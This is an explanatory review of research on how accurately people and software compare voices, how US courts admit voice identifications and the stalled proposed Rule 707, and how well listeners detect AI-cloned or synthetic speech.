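Seeing the system's output improved the performance of the 57 listeners who were shown it, but none achieved a better Cllr than the system itself. The best listener scored 0.43 (lower is better) by staying close to the system's answers. On accuracy, one listener matched the system and another exceeded it, with 89%. The rest made the system's answers worse more often than they improved them, although they could use both its output and what they heard.

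### A leaning towards "different speakers"

More than 90% of the unaided listeners leaned more towards "different speakers" than the system did. The researchers first suspected that the recordings were the cause, since a noisy phone call and an echoing interview make one man sound like two. Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested this in the project's second paper by warning one group of North Americans that the recording conditions would exaggerate differences, and by giving other groups clean studio versions of almost the same set of pairs.

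The warning did not reduce the bias. Clean audio made people more accurate, but if anything it increased the bias. The system also did better with clean audio, scoring 0.10 and making one error in 58 pairs. The best Australian listener scored 0.23 and made two errors, so a few people can judge strangers' voices very well when the recordings are good, but nothing in an ordinary trial identifies those people.

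The result agrees with the sorting experiments on television characters, in which people who didn't know the voices took one woman's recordings for those of several women. Witnesses at the parades, by contrast, accepted the wrong man most of the time, probably because the task was different. Witnesses at a parade assume the police have a suspect, whereas people comparing two recordings have no reason to expect either answer. A parade also gives witnesses nine chances to find a match, so they can reject each voice fairly often and still end up accepting one.

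A trial is more like the voice parade than the neutral pair of recordings, because jurors know that the prosecution believes the defendant is the speaker and have often heard other evidence against him. Basu and colleagues gave listeners no case context, so their results can't show whether such knowledge would cancel the leaning towards "different speakers", reverse it or have no effect.

### Twelve ears or more

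Jurors also discuss what they hear. In the project's third paper, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) asked groups of Australians to choose a foreperson, listen together over a video call and agree on an answer for each of 12 pairs. They had wanted groups of 12, but many volunteers didn't turn up. The 23 groups analysed had at least five members each, and only one had all 12.

Groups scored better than individuals, and better than the average of their members' separate answers. The researchers had not expected the second result, because earlier work on numerical estimates had found that seeing other people's answers makes a crowd less accurate. Perhaps discussion let members point out details others had missed, but the experiment did not test why it helped.

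The system had a better Cllr than 18 of the 23 groups. The comparison changes if the magnitude of the answers is ignored and only errors are counted. When answers of exactly 1 were counted as errors, the system made fewer errors than 13 groups, tied with eight and did worse than two. When those answers were left out, it did better than ten groups, tied with five and did worse than eight, three of which made no errors.

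The test was unusually hard on the system. The researchers spread their 12 pairs evenly across its known range of scores, which over-represented pairs it handled badly. Its Cllr on these pairs was 0.60, whereas random selections of 12 typically gave 0.41. With so few pairs, a single mistake also shifts a group's error rate by about eight percentage points. Bali and colleagues conclude that the system would outperform most juries. Their data support this for judging the strength of evidence, but don't show that juries would be wrong much more often than the software about whether two voices match.

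The researchers also have a stake in the answer. Several of them worked at the Aston University laboratory that helped develop the system, and the 2023 paper discloses that Geoffrey Morrison, the senior researcher, directs a company that charges for forensic voice comparison. An independent comparison is therefore valuable.

In *Eliciting and evaluating likelihood ratios for speaker recognition by human listeners* (2022), Hughes, Llamas and Kettig used a different commercial system and different speakers. They paired ten-second phone and studio recordings of young men with a standard southern English accent, making 90 pairs. Each of 81 British listeners judged 30 pairs, rating how similar the two voices were and how typical the first was of its accent. Typicality matters because recordings of two different men can sound alike if many men have similar voices.

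The researchers took the median ratings for each pair and turned them into a single likelihood ratio. These pooled judgements had an equal error rate of 26.67% (a d′ of about 1.25), so the listeners as a group got about one pair in four wrong. The machine's equal error rate was 4.44%. Individual listeners' rates ranged from 13.3% to 66.7%, and both the best and the worst listeners said they knew the accent very well.

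Adding the pooled human ratings to the machine's scores left the error rate at 4.44% but made the machine's four errors less extreme, because the listeners had either judged those pairs correctly or given less extreme wrong ratings. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated, so Hughes and colleagues suggest that people and machines respond to different information in speech.

This small gain is compatible with the losses among Basu's listeners who saw the system's answers. Hughes and his colleagues combined the scores using a statistical formula that set the weight of the pooled ratings. A single listener adjusting a machine's answer has to guess that weight.

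Software has not always outperformed people. Bali and colleagues describe a study by Park and co-workers in which listeners' pooled judgements beat an older type of system on clean sentences of under two seconds. In two other studies, trained phoneticians matched or outperformed the automatic systems of their time. The people in these studies had advantages that a lone judge lacks, either combined judgements or years of training.

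### How little the law requires

In US federal courts, under Rule 901(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can identify a voice after hearing it at any time, in person or in a recording, if the circumstances connect it with the alleged speaker. The witness may have become familiar with the voice before or after the speech in dispute. For example, an investigator who first hears a suspect in an interview could then testify that the suspect is the man on an earlier wiretap.

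The party offering the identification needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it correct. The judge doesn't have to think it is probably correct. The rule itself doesn't require a minimum period of acquaintance, a voice parade or a test of the witness's ability. It covers both a woman who recognises her husband of twenty years and an officer who has heard the defendant once, although their accuracy is likely to differ greatly. Judges can still exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

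The main argument for this low threshold is that it determines only whether the jury hears the evidence, not whether the jury believes it. In cross-examination, a defence lawyer can ask how long the witness heard the voice, how noisy the place was and whether the police suggested a name. The jury can then weigh the identification alongside the other evidence. A stricter rule would also exclude some correct identifications in crimes where the offender wore a mask and the voice was the best evidence available.

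Many judges also regard recognising voices as an ordinary skill. Basu and colleagues cite *Bulejcik v The Queen* (1996), in which the High Court of Australia called it "a commonplace of human experience" and accepted that jurors could compare recordings themselves, subject to a warning. In *United States v Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico went further and excluded a voice comparison expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices. Neither court addressed the difference between recognising a familiar voice, which is commonplace, and matching a stranger's.

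The ruling in the English case of *R v Flynn* (2008) is harder to defend. Phonetics experts had said the covert recordings were too poor for them to compare. Partly because of that poor quality, the Court of Appeal ruled that the trial court should not have admitted police officers' identifications. But it also indicated that jurors should be allowed to compare such recordings with the defendants' voices in court, guided by the voice evidence. If trained listeners can't make the comparison, there is little reason to trust untrained jurors to make it.

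Cross-examination can expose a liar or a gap in someone's account, but it is less likely to reveal a sincere mistake, because the witness has nothing to hide. Mock-juror studies cited in *Voice parade procedures* indicate that jurors tend to find voice identification convincing, especially from a confident witness, yet in those parade experiments confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

Gary Edmond, a legal scholar and one of Basu's co-authors, also objects that other evidence in the case can influence how jurors hear a recording. They may then treat the apparent match as independent support for that evidence, so the same evidence counts twice. Instructing jurors to listen carefully would not prevent this.

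The research justifies treating identifications of familiar and unfamiliar voices differently, even if the same rule continues to admit both. Courts should continue to hear a long-standing friend's identification on roughly the present terms. Before a jury hears an identification from a witness who didn't know the speaker, there should be some record of how the witness did when the answer wasn't obvious, such as the result of a voice parade held before the witness learned whom the police suspected. Picking the suspect from a fair parade might carry a likelihood ratio of about four or five. Playing a witness only the defendant's voice and asking whether it is the right one is not a comparable test.

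Basu and colleagues want judges to stop comparing voices themselves and rely exclusively on expert testimony based on validated systems. When there are two usable recordings, their results and those of Hughes are good reasons to hear the expert. But in many earwitness cases nobody recorded the offender, so software has nothing to compare with the defendant's voice. Courts will still have to decide what to do with the witness's memory.

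### Attempts to change the rules

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, has been discussing AI since October 2023. According to the National Law Review, the committee was considering two proposals in November 2024. One would amend Rule 901, which covers how to show that evidence is authentic, and the other would create a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence.

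Proposed Rule 707 concerns output that a party openly presents as a machine's work. The draft quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* applies when a party offers such output without an expert and the output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if it came from a witness. The rule would hold the output to that same standard, set out in Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. For example, the rule would cover a score from voice comparison software if a prosecutor introduced the score without calling anyone to explain it.

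UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* notes that the committee voted eight to one to seek public comment on Rule 707, but stressed that publication created no presumption in favour of enacting it. Comments closed in February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recorded testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's aims but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage lawyers to introduce unreliable evidence. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

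On May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. In its report ten days later, the committee recommended no action "at this time" and said that it had revised the text and planned further work. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee planned to hold a mini-conference on the draft in the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

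Even if it passed, Rule 707 would do little about voice clones. Bloomberg Law describes its scope as AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. Someone who fakes a phone call presents it as an ordinary recording of a person, so its authenticity is a question for Rule 901. The committee has moved even less on that rule. Neither the evidence proposals approved for publication in June 2025 (Rule 707 and an amendment to Rule 609) nor the committee's May 2026 recommendations (on Rules 609, 902(1) and 104) would change Rule 901.

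The committee has discussed a draft Rule 901(c) aimed at fabricated evidence. A party who objected to a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. Requiring evidence from the objector would protect genuine recordings from routine challenges, but an objector without access to the original file or money for an expert may be unable to produce it.

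For now, the standard for voice identification by people is lower than the one proposed for machines, although the machines did better in these comparisons. If a woman hears a cloned recording of her brother and truthfully says that it sounds like him, her statement is probably enough for a federal court to let the jury hear it.

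## Can people tell synthetic speech from human speech?

Someone who hears a convincing copy of a voice could still catch it if the speech sounded artificial. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) report what they describe as the largest listening study so far of how often people manage this. In each round of a game on a public website, players listened to one English clip as often as they liked and answered "real" or "fake". The site then showed them the right answer and the result from the researchers' own detector. The players, 1,768 people, made 35,532 judgements. The fake clips came from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems.

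Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips, but they also judged 35.9% of the real clips to be fake. The detector was right 94.5% of the time, although its accuracy dropped to about 84% on two types of system.

Synthetic speech from some systems was much harder to detect than speech from others. Players spotted only 61.3% of clips from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI (Müller also works for Resemble AI), compared with 65.9% from systems that generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text, and about 75% from an older family of text-to-speech systems. The commercial voices, which fooled players most often, are also among the easiest to obtain because anyone can buy access to them.

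The overall figure of 71.2% depends on which fakes people heard. The site more often played fakes from systems that had fooled earlier players, so a system that players caught 90% of the time was played about a fifth as often as one they caught 50% of the time. An even selection from the 138 systems would have been somewhat easier to judge.

### Have listeners become more suspicious?

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) reported results from an earlier version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems. Those players correctly identified 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the real clips. Accuracy on fakes has barely changed since then, while accuracy on real clips has fallen by 8.6 percentage points. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift" and conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have come to distrust authentic speech.

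The false alarm rate did rise, but the rest of the conclusion doesn't follow. Players who had only become more suspicious would also have caught more fakes. With the same sensitivity as in 2021 and a false alarm rate of 35.9%, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71.2%.

Müller and Choong don't calculate d′, but their pooled rates give about 1.21 for 2021 and 0.92 for 2026, so the later players were worse at separating the two kinds of clip. The criterion c moved from zero to −0.10, which means they were also slightly more inclined to answer "fake".

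Better fakes could explain the lower sensitivity without any change in listeners' hearing or attention, because the clips were different. The fakes in the later game came from many newer systems, and two of the three collections that supplied the real clips appeared only after 2021.

Players may also have learned to answer "fake" because fakes were more common. Müller and Choong report an overall accuracy of 68.7%, which fits their separate rates for real and fake clips only if about 65% of the judgements were of fakes, although the published design gave each clip an even chance of being real. Their figures for newer and older types of system imply the same share. Players saw the right answer after every round, so they could have noticed the imbalance, and even a slight adjustment to it would produce the lean towards "fake" in the data. The 2021 figures can't show whether the mix was the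 same then, because the accuracy rates for real and fake clips were almost equal.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* provides evidence for another explanation, that good fakes make people doubt real speech. In two experiments run on the same day in October 2024, two groups of 50 British listeners judged the same 40 human recordings. One group heard them mixed with 40 generic AI voices, created by specifying a gender, age and accent, and the other heard them mixed with clones of the 40 speakers. The first group judged 81% of the human recordings to be human, and the second 62%.

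The 19-point gap is more than twice the fall between the two versions of the game, and a change in public attitudes can't explain it because the groups were tested on the same day. The researchers suggest that listeners doubt their own judgment when the fakes are convincing. Müller and Choong's players may have done the same, since many of the newer systems produce better speech.

Other recent listeners also answered "human" more readily than "AI-generated", including both groups in the October 2024 experiments and those tested by Barrington and colleagues. The 2021 players didn't lean either way. These experiments used different participants and clips, so they can't establish a trend, but their results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of trust in recorded speech.

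Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would directly test whether the fakes have become harder to distinguish or the public has become more suspicious. So far, the evidence is stronger for the first explanation. Müller and Choong's practical worry applies either way, because a journalist or a court loses useful evidence whenever someone wrongly dismisses a real recording.

### Clones made with commercial software

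Barrington and colleagues tested 300 people on 40 clips each, half of which were voice clones made with ElevenLabs. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.73. On the clones, 21% of listeners did no better than chance, even though everyone had heard two labelled examples of real speech and two of synthetic speech before starting.

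The British listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did much worse. They judged clones human 58% of the time and human recordings human 62% of the time. Their average d′ was 0.10, not reliably different from zero. A third group of 50 heard every type of voice mixed together and judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the human recordings to be human.

Generic voices were easier to detect than clones, although ElevenLabs software produced both. Listeners took generic voices for human 41% of the time in the first experiment and 39% in the third. Clones may be harder to detect because they keep some of the irregularities of the voice they copy, but the experiments did not test this.

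The title refers to several experiments in which people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than they did photographs of real faces. The researchers looked for a similar effect in voices and found none on average, although listeners rated some clones as more real than the speakers they copied.

San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, tested 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese. Each listener judged 80 clips in the two languages. Half were real recordings from audiobooks and celebrity interviews, and half were ElevenLabs clones that each spoke the same words as one of the real clips. Listeners were right 59.11% of the time overall.

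Spanish listeners did best on interviews in Spanish, where they accepted 77.5% of the real clips and caught 71.1% of the clones. Japanese listeners could not tell real clips from clones in the Spanish interviews. They called 38.9% of the clones and 40.4% of the real clips artificial, so they leaned towards answering "natural" for both. They had some ability to tell them apart in their own language, catching 48.9% of the clones in Japanese interviews and rejecting only 19.6% of the real clips.

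San Segundo and colleagues also asked listeners whether they knew each celebrity's voice. Those who said they did were not reliably better at judging whether it was real. However, the researchers did not test whether these listeners could recognize the voices, and an earlier experiment they cite found accuracy of about 80% for famous voices.

### Finding the synthetic parts

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 American listeners to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. Of the 20 clips, five were authentic and five fully synthetic. The other ten were real recordings with up to three synthetic passages spliced in. The researchers added quiet environmental noise to all of them.

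Listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech as synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe this as detection below chance, but the figure isn't comparable to 8.3% on a yes-or-no test, because a listener who marks nothing scores 0% on synthetic clips and 100% on authentic ones. These listeners rarely marked anything. They marked 3.6% of the speech in authentic clips, so they were about 2.3 times as likely to mark a moment of synthetic speech as a moment of authentic speech. Across all the clips, the researchers calculated a d′ of 0.43, which is low but not zero.

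They also combined everyone's marks into a single verdict on each clip. A clip with no marks counted as authentic, one with marks on up to 70% of its length as partly synthetic, and one with more as fully synthetic. By this rule, all five fully synthetic clips counted as only partly synthetic. The group had noticed something wrong with each clip but underestimated how much of it was synthetic.

Listeners also rated each clip on qualities such as how mechanical, expressive and clear it sounded, and these ratings separated the types of clip more clearly. On average, authentic clips got the best ratings and fully synthetic clips the worst. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that listeners perceive differences that they don't use when deciding whether a clip is authentic. There is a weaker hint of this in the October 2024 experiments, where listeners who couldn't tell clones from humans still rated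 the clones as slightly more dominant, at 49.4 out of 100 compared with 44.0 for the humans.

Such ratings may be of little help to someone judging a single recording, because an average over many people and clips can reveal a difference too small for one listener to rely on. AI voices also don't always make a worse impression. The British listeners rated the generic AI voices as more trustworthy than the human ones before they knew that any of the voices were artificial.

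Erscoi and Kinnunen varied the context in three ways, and none had a reliable overall effect on detection, although they had expected context to matter more. They told some listeners that they were evaluating a promising technology and others that a malicious group was targeting the platform. They also showed pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips, and labelled a random half of the clips as coming from a verified source. With 47 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

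### Why the scores differ

People scored higher in some earlier experiments. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people judged speech in English or Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes and accepted 67.8% of the real clips as human. The fakes came from an openly available system that the researchers described as an older approach, and each language had only one speaker. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which combined 56 papers on images, video, text and sound. Average accuracy was 55.5% overall and 62% for audio, the highest of any medium.

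The table compares the experiments in which listeners classified one clip at a time. The d′ values come from the average rates, so they can differ from an average of individual listeners' scores. For generic voices, the researchers' average of individual scores was 1.30.

| Experiment | Synthetic speech | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* | 13 systems | 73% | 27% | 1.21 |
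| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* | Generic commercial voices | 59% | 19% | 1.11 |
| Mai and colleagues | One older open system | 73% | 32% | 1.07 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 71% | 36% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial clones | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| San Segundo and colleagues | Commercial clones | 52% | 34% | 0.46 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* | Commercial clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |

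The software explains part of the pattern. All three experiments with commercial clones used ElevenLabs, and they had the three lowest values of d′. Müller and Choong's hit rate for commercial systems, 61.3%, is close to what Barrington and colleagues found.

How researchers chose their clips probably affected the results too. San Segundo and colleagues made at least three versions of each clone, sometimes adjusting the transcript to make the voice sound more natural, and then agreed on one. In the October 2024 experiments, the researchers replaced any clone with obvious flaws. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 speakers and describe no such selection. A fraudster preparing a voicemail can also discard bad attempts, so the experiments with selected clips are the better guide to how well people detect carefully made fakes, but someone using a voice clone live can't try each sentence several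 times.

Editing for the October 2024 experiments also removed clues from the human recordings. To compare the voices under ideal conditions, the researchers cut breaths, clicks and background noise from both kinds of clip, and chose human recordings without stumbles or hesitations. Real people sound less human without breaths and hesitations, so the near-zero d′ for clones may underestimate how well people can tell the two apart in unedited speech.

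Clones seem more convincing when the speech is scripted. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged unscripted clips more accurately than scripted ones. In San Segundo's experiment, Spanish listeners judging clips in their own language were right on 74.5% of the interviews and 57.5% of the audiobooks. Interviews contain hesitations, restarts and uneven timing, which are hard for software to reproduce. The Japanese listeners did not show this advantage. They accepted more of the real Japanese interviews than of the real audiobooks, but caught 48.9% of the cloned interviews compared with 65.4% of the cloned audiobooks. San Segundo and colleagues suggest that the Japanese interview clones may have been better than expected.

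Longer clips help people somewhat in telling synthetic speech from human speech. Accuracy rose with duration in Barrington's experiment, where clips ranged from under a second to 53 seconds. Mai and colleagues used clips of two to 11 seconds and found no reliable effect of duration when people heard one clip at a time. Perhaps a flaw is more likely to appear in half a minute of speech, but a few extra seconds make little difference.

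Direct comparison helps much more. Some of Mai's listeners heard a real and a synthetic recording of the same sentence and correctly identified the fake 85.6% of the time. Part of the gain comes from having two clips to judge, since people with the same sensitivity as those who heard single clips should get about 78% of the pairs right. The rest of the gain suggests that a matching real recording makes flaws easier to hear, but someone who receives a suspicious call won't have a genuine recording of the same words.

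The scores of Müller and Choong's players may overestimate how well the general public would do, because the players chose to play a detection game, tended to be young and got feedback after every answer. Most of the other experiments paid people to take part and did not tell them whether they were right.

### What people listen for

In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) asked 1,212 Americans to judge 20 clips each as human or synthetic and say whether anything they heard had affected their decision. The clips came from three collections that researchers use to develop detectors. Two members of the team sorted more than 24,000 answers into categories.

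Prosody, which included tone, rhythm and emotion, was the largest category, with 22% of the coded reasons. Speaking style, including accent, pronunciation and choice of words, made up 18%. Many people gave only a general impression that the voice sounded robotic (18%) or human (17%). Recording quality accounted for 14%, and breathing and other bodily sounds for 5%. People mentioned pauses (4%) and speed (2%) least often.

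Listeners did best when they cited pauses, speed or recording quality, but these were not the cues they mentioned most. When they mentioned breathing or a generally human quality while judging a fake, they were wrong more often than right. One listener thought a fake was real because of audible breathing, while another thought a real man was fake because they couldn't hear him breathe. Breathing is a weak cue if software can generate it and editors can remove it.

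Accents also misled listeners. Several people thought that a computer couldn't produce a convincing accent, and one thought the same of speech disorders. Another, who had treated accents as proof of a human speaker, began to doubt this after hearing an Irish one. The British listeners in the October 2024 experiments were more likely to call a voice human if it had a British accent than an American one. This effect did not differ systematically between human and synthetic voices, so accent influenced people's answers without helping them tell the two apart.

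An accent helps listeners more when they know how the speaker should sound. In San Segundo's experiment, Spanish listeners mentioned regional speech six times and were right every time. One rejected a clone because it had a Castilian accent, whereas the celebrity it copied had an Andalusian one. Another noticed that a clone's "s" sounds were more emphatic than the real speaker's.

Background sounds are an unreliable clue. Some of Warren's listeners took laughter or other voices in the background as signs of a live recording. Spanish listeners in San Segundo's experiment mentioned background noise five times and were right each time, and two others correctly cited a pop in the microphone. But anyone can add such sounds to a synthetic voice, as Erscoi and Kinnunen did with all their synthetic clips, so whether noise indicates a real voice depends on how the fakes were made.

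People also found innocent explanations for the flaws they heard. Some of Warren's listeners decided that an odd-sounding fake was a person speaking through a filter or a bad microphone. One thought a flat delivery was normal for a news reporter. Such explanations are often correct for real recordings, so it is difficult to advise people simply to distrust anything that sounds strange.

The reasons listeners give may not reflect how they decide. Mai and colleagues found that people named the same features, such as pauses, tone and intonation, whether they were right or wrong. A listener who says the pauses sounded wrong may have heard a real flaw or may be justifying a guess. Warren's clips also came from older systems, so a cue that worked on them may be less useful now.

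### Examples, practice and expertise

Hearing examples of fakes before the test helps only a little. Mai and colleagues played half of their listeners five synthetic clips, labeled as fake. The other half instead listed possible uses of synthetic speech and gave their opinion of its effect on society. The examples raised scores by about 3.8 points out of 100. Because the scores took confidence into account, this doesn't mean that people got 3.8% more clips right. A completely confident correct answer earned 100, a guess 50 and a completely confident wrong answer zero.

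Listeners in that experiment did not improve over 20 clips, and neither did Warren's. Neither group was told which answers were correct. Mai and colleagues also found that people who replayed clips more often were no more accurate, and that spending longer on the test made almost no difference.

Feedback seems to help more in the early rounds. Müller and Choong's players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds, compared with 71.0% for those who had played more than 15 rounds. Accuracy stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Only 136 people reached round 50, and some of the rise may have occurred because players who did well were more willing to continue.

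Players could also have scored higher without getting better at hearing the flaws. If about 65% of the clips were fake, a player with a d′ of 0.92 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 68% of the time. Learning to answer "fake" more often could raise this to about 71% without any change in d′. Separate learning curves for real and fake clips would show how much of the gain came from players getting better at telling them apart.

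Training people to notice specific cues has helped modestly. Sun and colleagues describe a short course that taught undergraduates to listen for pitch, pauses, breaths, audio quality and the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". Afterwards, the students gave fewer "unsure" answers and correctly classified more of the clips they had been unsure about.

A course that only made people more suspicious would lead them to reject more real voices. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of faces in which training helped people spot more fakes but also made them reject more real ones. Warren and colleagues raise the same concern about call centres, where employees trained to distrust voices could turn away genuine customers. Tests of training should therefore report how many real voices people reject as well as how many fakes they catch.

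Technical expertise helps slightly at most. Müller and Choong asked players to rate their computer skills from one to five. Those who chose five had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. The difference, which Müller and Choong describe as about four points, is statistically reliable, but it relies on self-ratings, and people who call themselves experts may also try harder at such a game. The 2021 version found no benefit from experience in information technology.

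Eleven of San Segundo's Spanish listeners had advanced training in linguistics. This did not significantly predict accuracy, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage from training. Spanish listeners cited consonants for 13 answers, 11 of which were correct, and San Segundo and colleagues think such detail is worth using if a listener can hear it. However, those answers came from only five people, who mentioned consonants when they happened to notice something, so they don't show that a trained phonetician would do as well on every clip.

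The evidence on age is mixed. In the 2021 game, older players were worse at spotting fakes, and native English speakers did better than others. Müller and Choong found no meaningful effect of age or native language in the later version, but their analysis of age covered only players between 18 and 49. Barrington found no significant effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77. Their average age was 35, though, so the result is weak evidence about people in their seventies, whom fraudsters might target by phone.

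Combining several people's judgements has helped more than training individuals. When Mai and colleagues averaged different listeners' confidence-weighted answers to each clip, a randomly chosen fake ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip about 96% of the time, compared with about 74% for individual answers. People evidently made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. The method depends on each listener hearing at least some difference, so it would probably work less well on clones like those from October 2024. It could help a newsroom assess a leaked recording, but someone answering the phone usually has to decide alone.

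## Does a cloned voice pass for the person it copies?

A voice cloned to deceive a particular listener has to sound human and like the right person. Commercial clones usually do when the listener has never met that person.

### Matching strangers to their clones

In Barrington and colleagues' identity task, 304 people each heard 40 pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The clips in a pair always contained different words. Each clone came from two short recordings of the speaker. For pairs of different speakers, the researchers used a voice comparison network to choose people who sounded alike. They did not tell listeners that some clips were synthetic.

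| What the pair contained | "Same" answers, median listener | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% | 85.7% to 100% |
| A speaker and their own clone | 83.3% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Two clips of one clone | 100% | 100% |
| Two similar-sounding real speakers | 11.1% | 0% to 22.2% |
| A speaker and a clone of someone else | 3.6% | 0% to 16.7% |
| Clones of two different speakers | 0% | 0% to 20% |

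While 58.6% of listeners matched every pair of real clips from the same speaker, only 26.6% matched every speaker with their clone. Still, listeners were far more likely to match a speaker with their clone than with a real person who sounded similar. They also confused the clones with each other no more often than they confused the real speakers, which suggests that the software didn't pull every voice towards an average.

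The 80% figure, rounded in the abstract from 83.3% in the paper's table, is the share of pairs that listeners judged to be the same speaker. It is often misread as the share of people who can't tell AI speech from human speech. A listener who noticed that one clip sounded slightly robotic could still have answered "same", because it sounded like a robotic version of the same woman. A separate group of people spotted only about 60% of the clones, but Yang and colleagues wrongly describe the two groups as the same listeners. This error makes it seem that individual people both matched a clone to its speaker and failed to notice that it was synthetic, which the experiment did not test.

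Unusual voices may be harder to copy. In the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), Pasquale Bottalico summarizes experiments with 12 speakers and more than 60 listeners. Six speakers had dysphonia, which makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. A commercial system cloned each speaker's voice from about a minute of speech.

Listeners were very accurate at judging whether two real clips came from the same speaker, but much less accurate when one clip was real and the other synthetic. The lower accuracy is hard to interpret because it is unclear from the summary whether "same" or "different" was the right answer for a speaker paired with their own clone. The results on authenticity are clearer. Listeners struggled to spot clones of healthy voices but did better with dysphonic ones, apparently because the software had smoothed out some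 of the roughness. The missing roughness would have been an obvious flaw to someone who knew one of the dysphonic speakers.

### Voices learned in the laboratory

Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, tested 25 people who had first learned the voices of four men, each presented with a name and a video of the man's face. By the end of training, participants identified the speakers 96.8% of the time on average. Then, in a brain scanner, they heard a real clip of one man followed by 12 test clips, and said for each test clip whether the speaker was the same man. They were right for 87.0% of the real test clips and 68.9% of the fake ones.

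When listeners heard a real clip of a man and then a clone of him, the correct answer was "same". A listener who recognised every clone as fake and so answered "different" would have scored badly. The 68.9% therefore measures how much of each man's identity the clones preserved, and can't be compared with detection rates.

Listeners rejected a clone of the right man 28.6% of the time and accepted a clone of the wrong man 29.9% of the time. Barrington's listeners rarely made the second mistake, which suggests that the older clones in this study made the four men harder to tell apart. Roswandowitz and her co-authors made the clones with a statistical voice conversion method based on Gaussian mixtures, which predates current neural systems. It preserved each voice's average pitch and pitch variation, but changed the spacing of the formants, the small irregularities in pitch and the speaking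 rate. Resonance seems to matter more than pitch for recognising a known speaker, so the altered formants may explain many of the errors.

In the scans, the auditory cortex responded more strongly to fake voices than to real ones, whether participants were judging who was speaking or comparing the words. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, responded less to fakes, but only when participants were judging identity. Roswandowitz and colleagues see these responses as a possible basis for strengthening people's resistance to fakes.

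That is optimistic, because matching fake voices was the only condition in which participants did poorly, and the nucleus accumbens may have been less active because the sounds were less useful for the task. The researchers offer a similar explanation. The response in the auditory cortex shows that the brain registers some acoustic difference, but a listener may be unable to use it. Participants also did not slow down after mistakes, which people often do when they sense an error.

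### Friends and one's own voice

Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, studied a situation closer to getting a call from a friend. They recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew neither speaker, rated the same voices.

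People who knew the speakers found the clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about equal to them, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Strangers in the October 2024 experiments in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also rated clones slightly more trustworthy than human recordings, but the difference was not reliable.

Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software moves accents and speaking styles towards a norm that strangers find pleasant. A friend may hear the same change as a loss. In support of this, clones that seemed closer to the original speaker got higher ratings on all four traits. The idea fits Barrington's finding that clones of different people remain distinct, since a clone can lose some of a person's habits and still sound much more like that person than like anyone else.

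These ratings show that people who know a speaker respond differently to a clone than people who don't, so tests on strangers may be a poor guide to how a clone would affect the speaker's family. The ratings don't measure how often listeners detect a clone, because someone might find a friend's clone slightly less trustworthy without suspecting that it is synthetic, or rate a clone highly while knowing that it is.

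People also notice a difference between their own voice and a clone of it. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rate how much clips sounded like them, from one to seven. Real recordings averaged 6.74, clones made from about ten seconds of speech averaged 4.36, and synthetic versions of another person's voice averaged 1.48.

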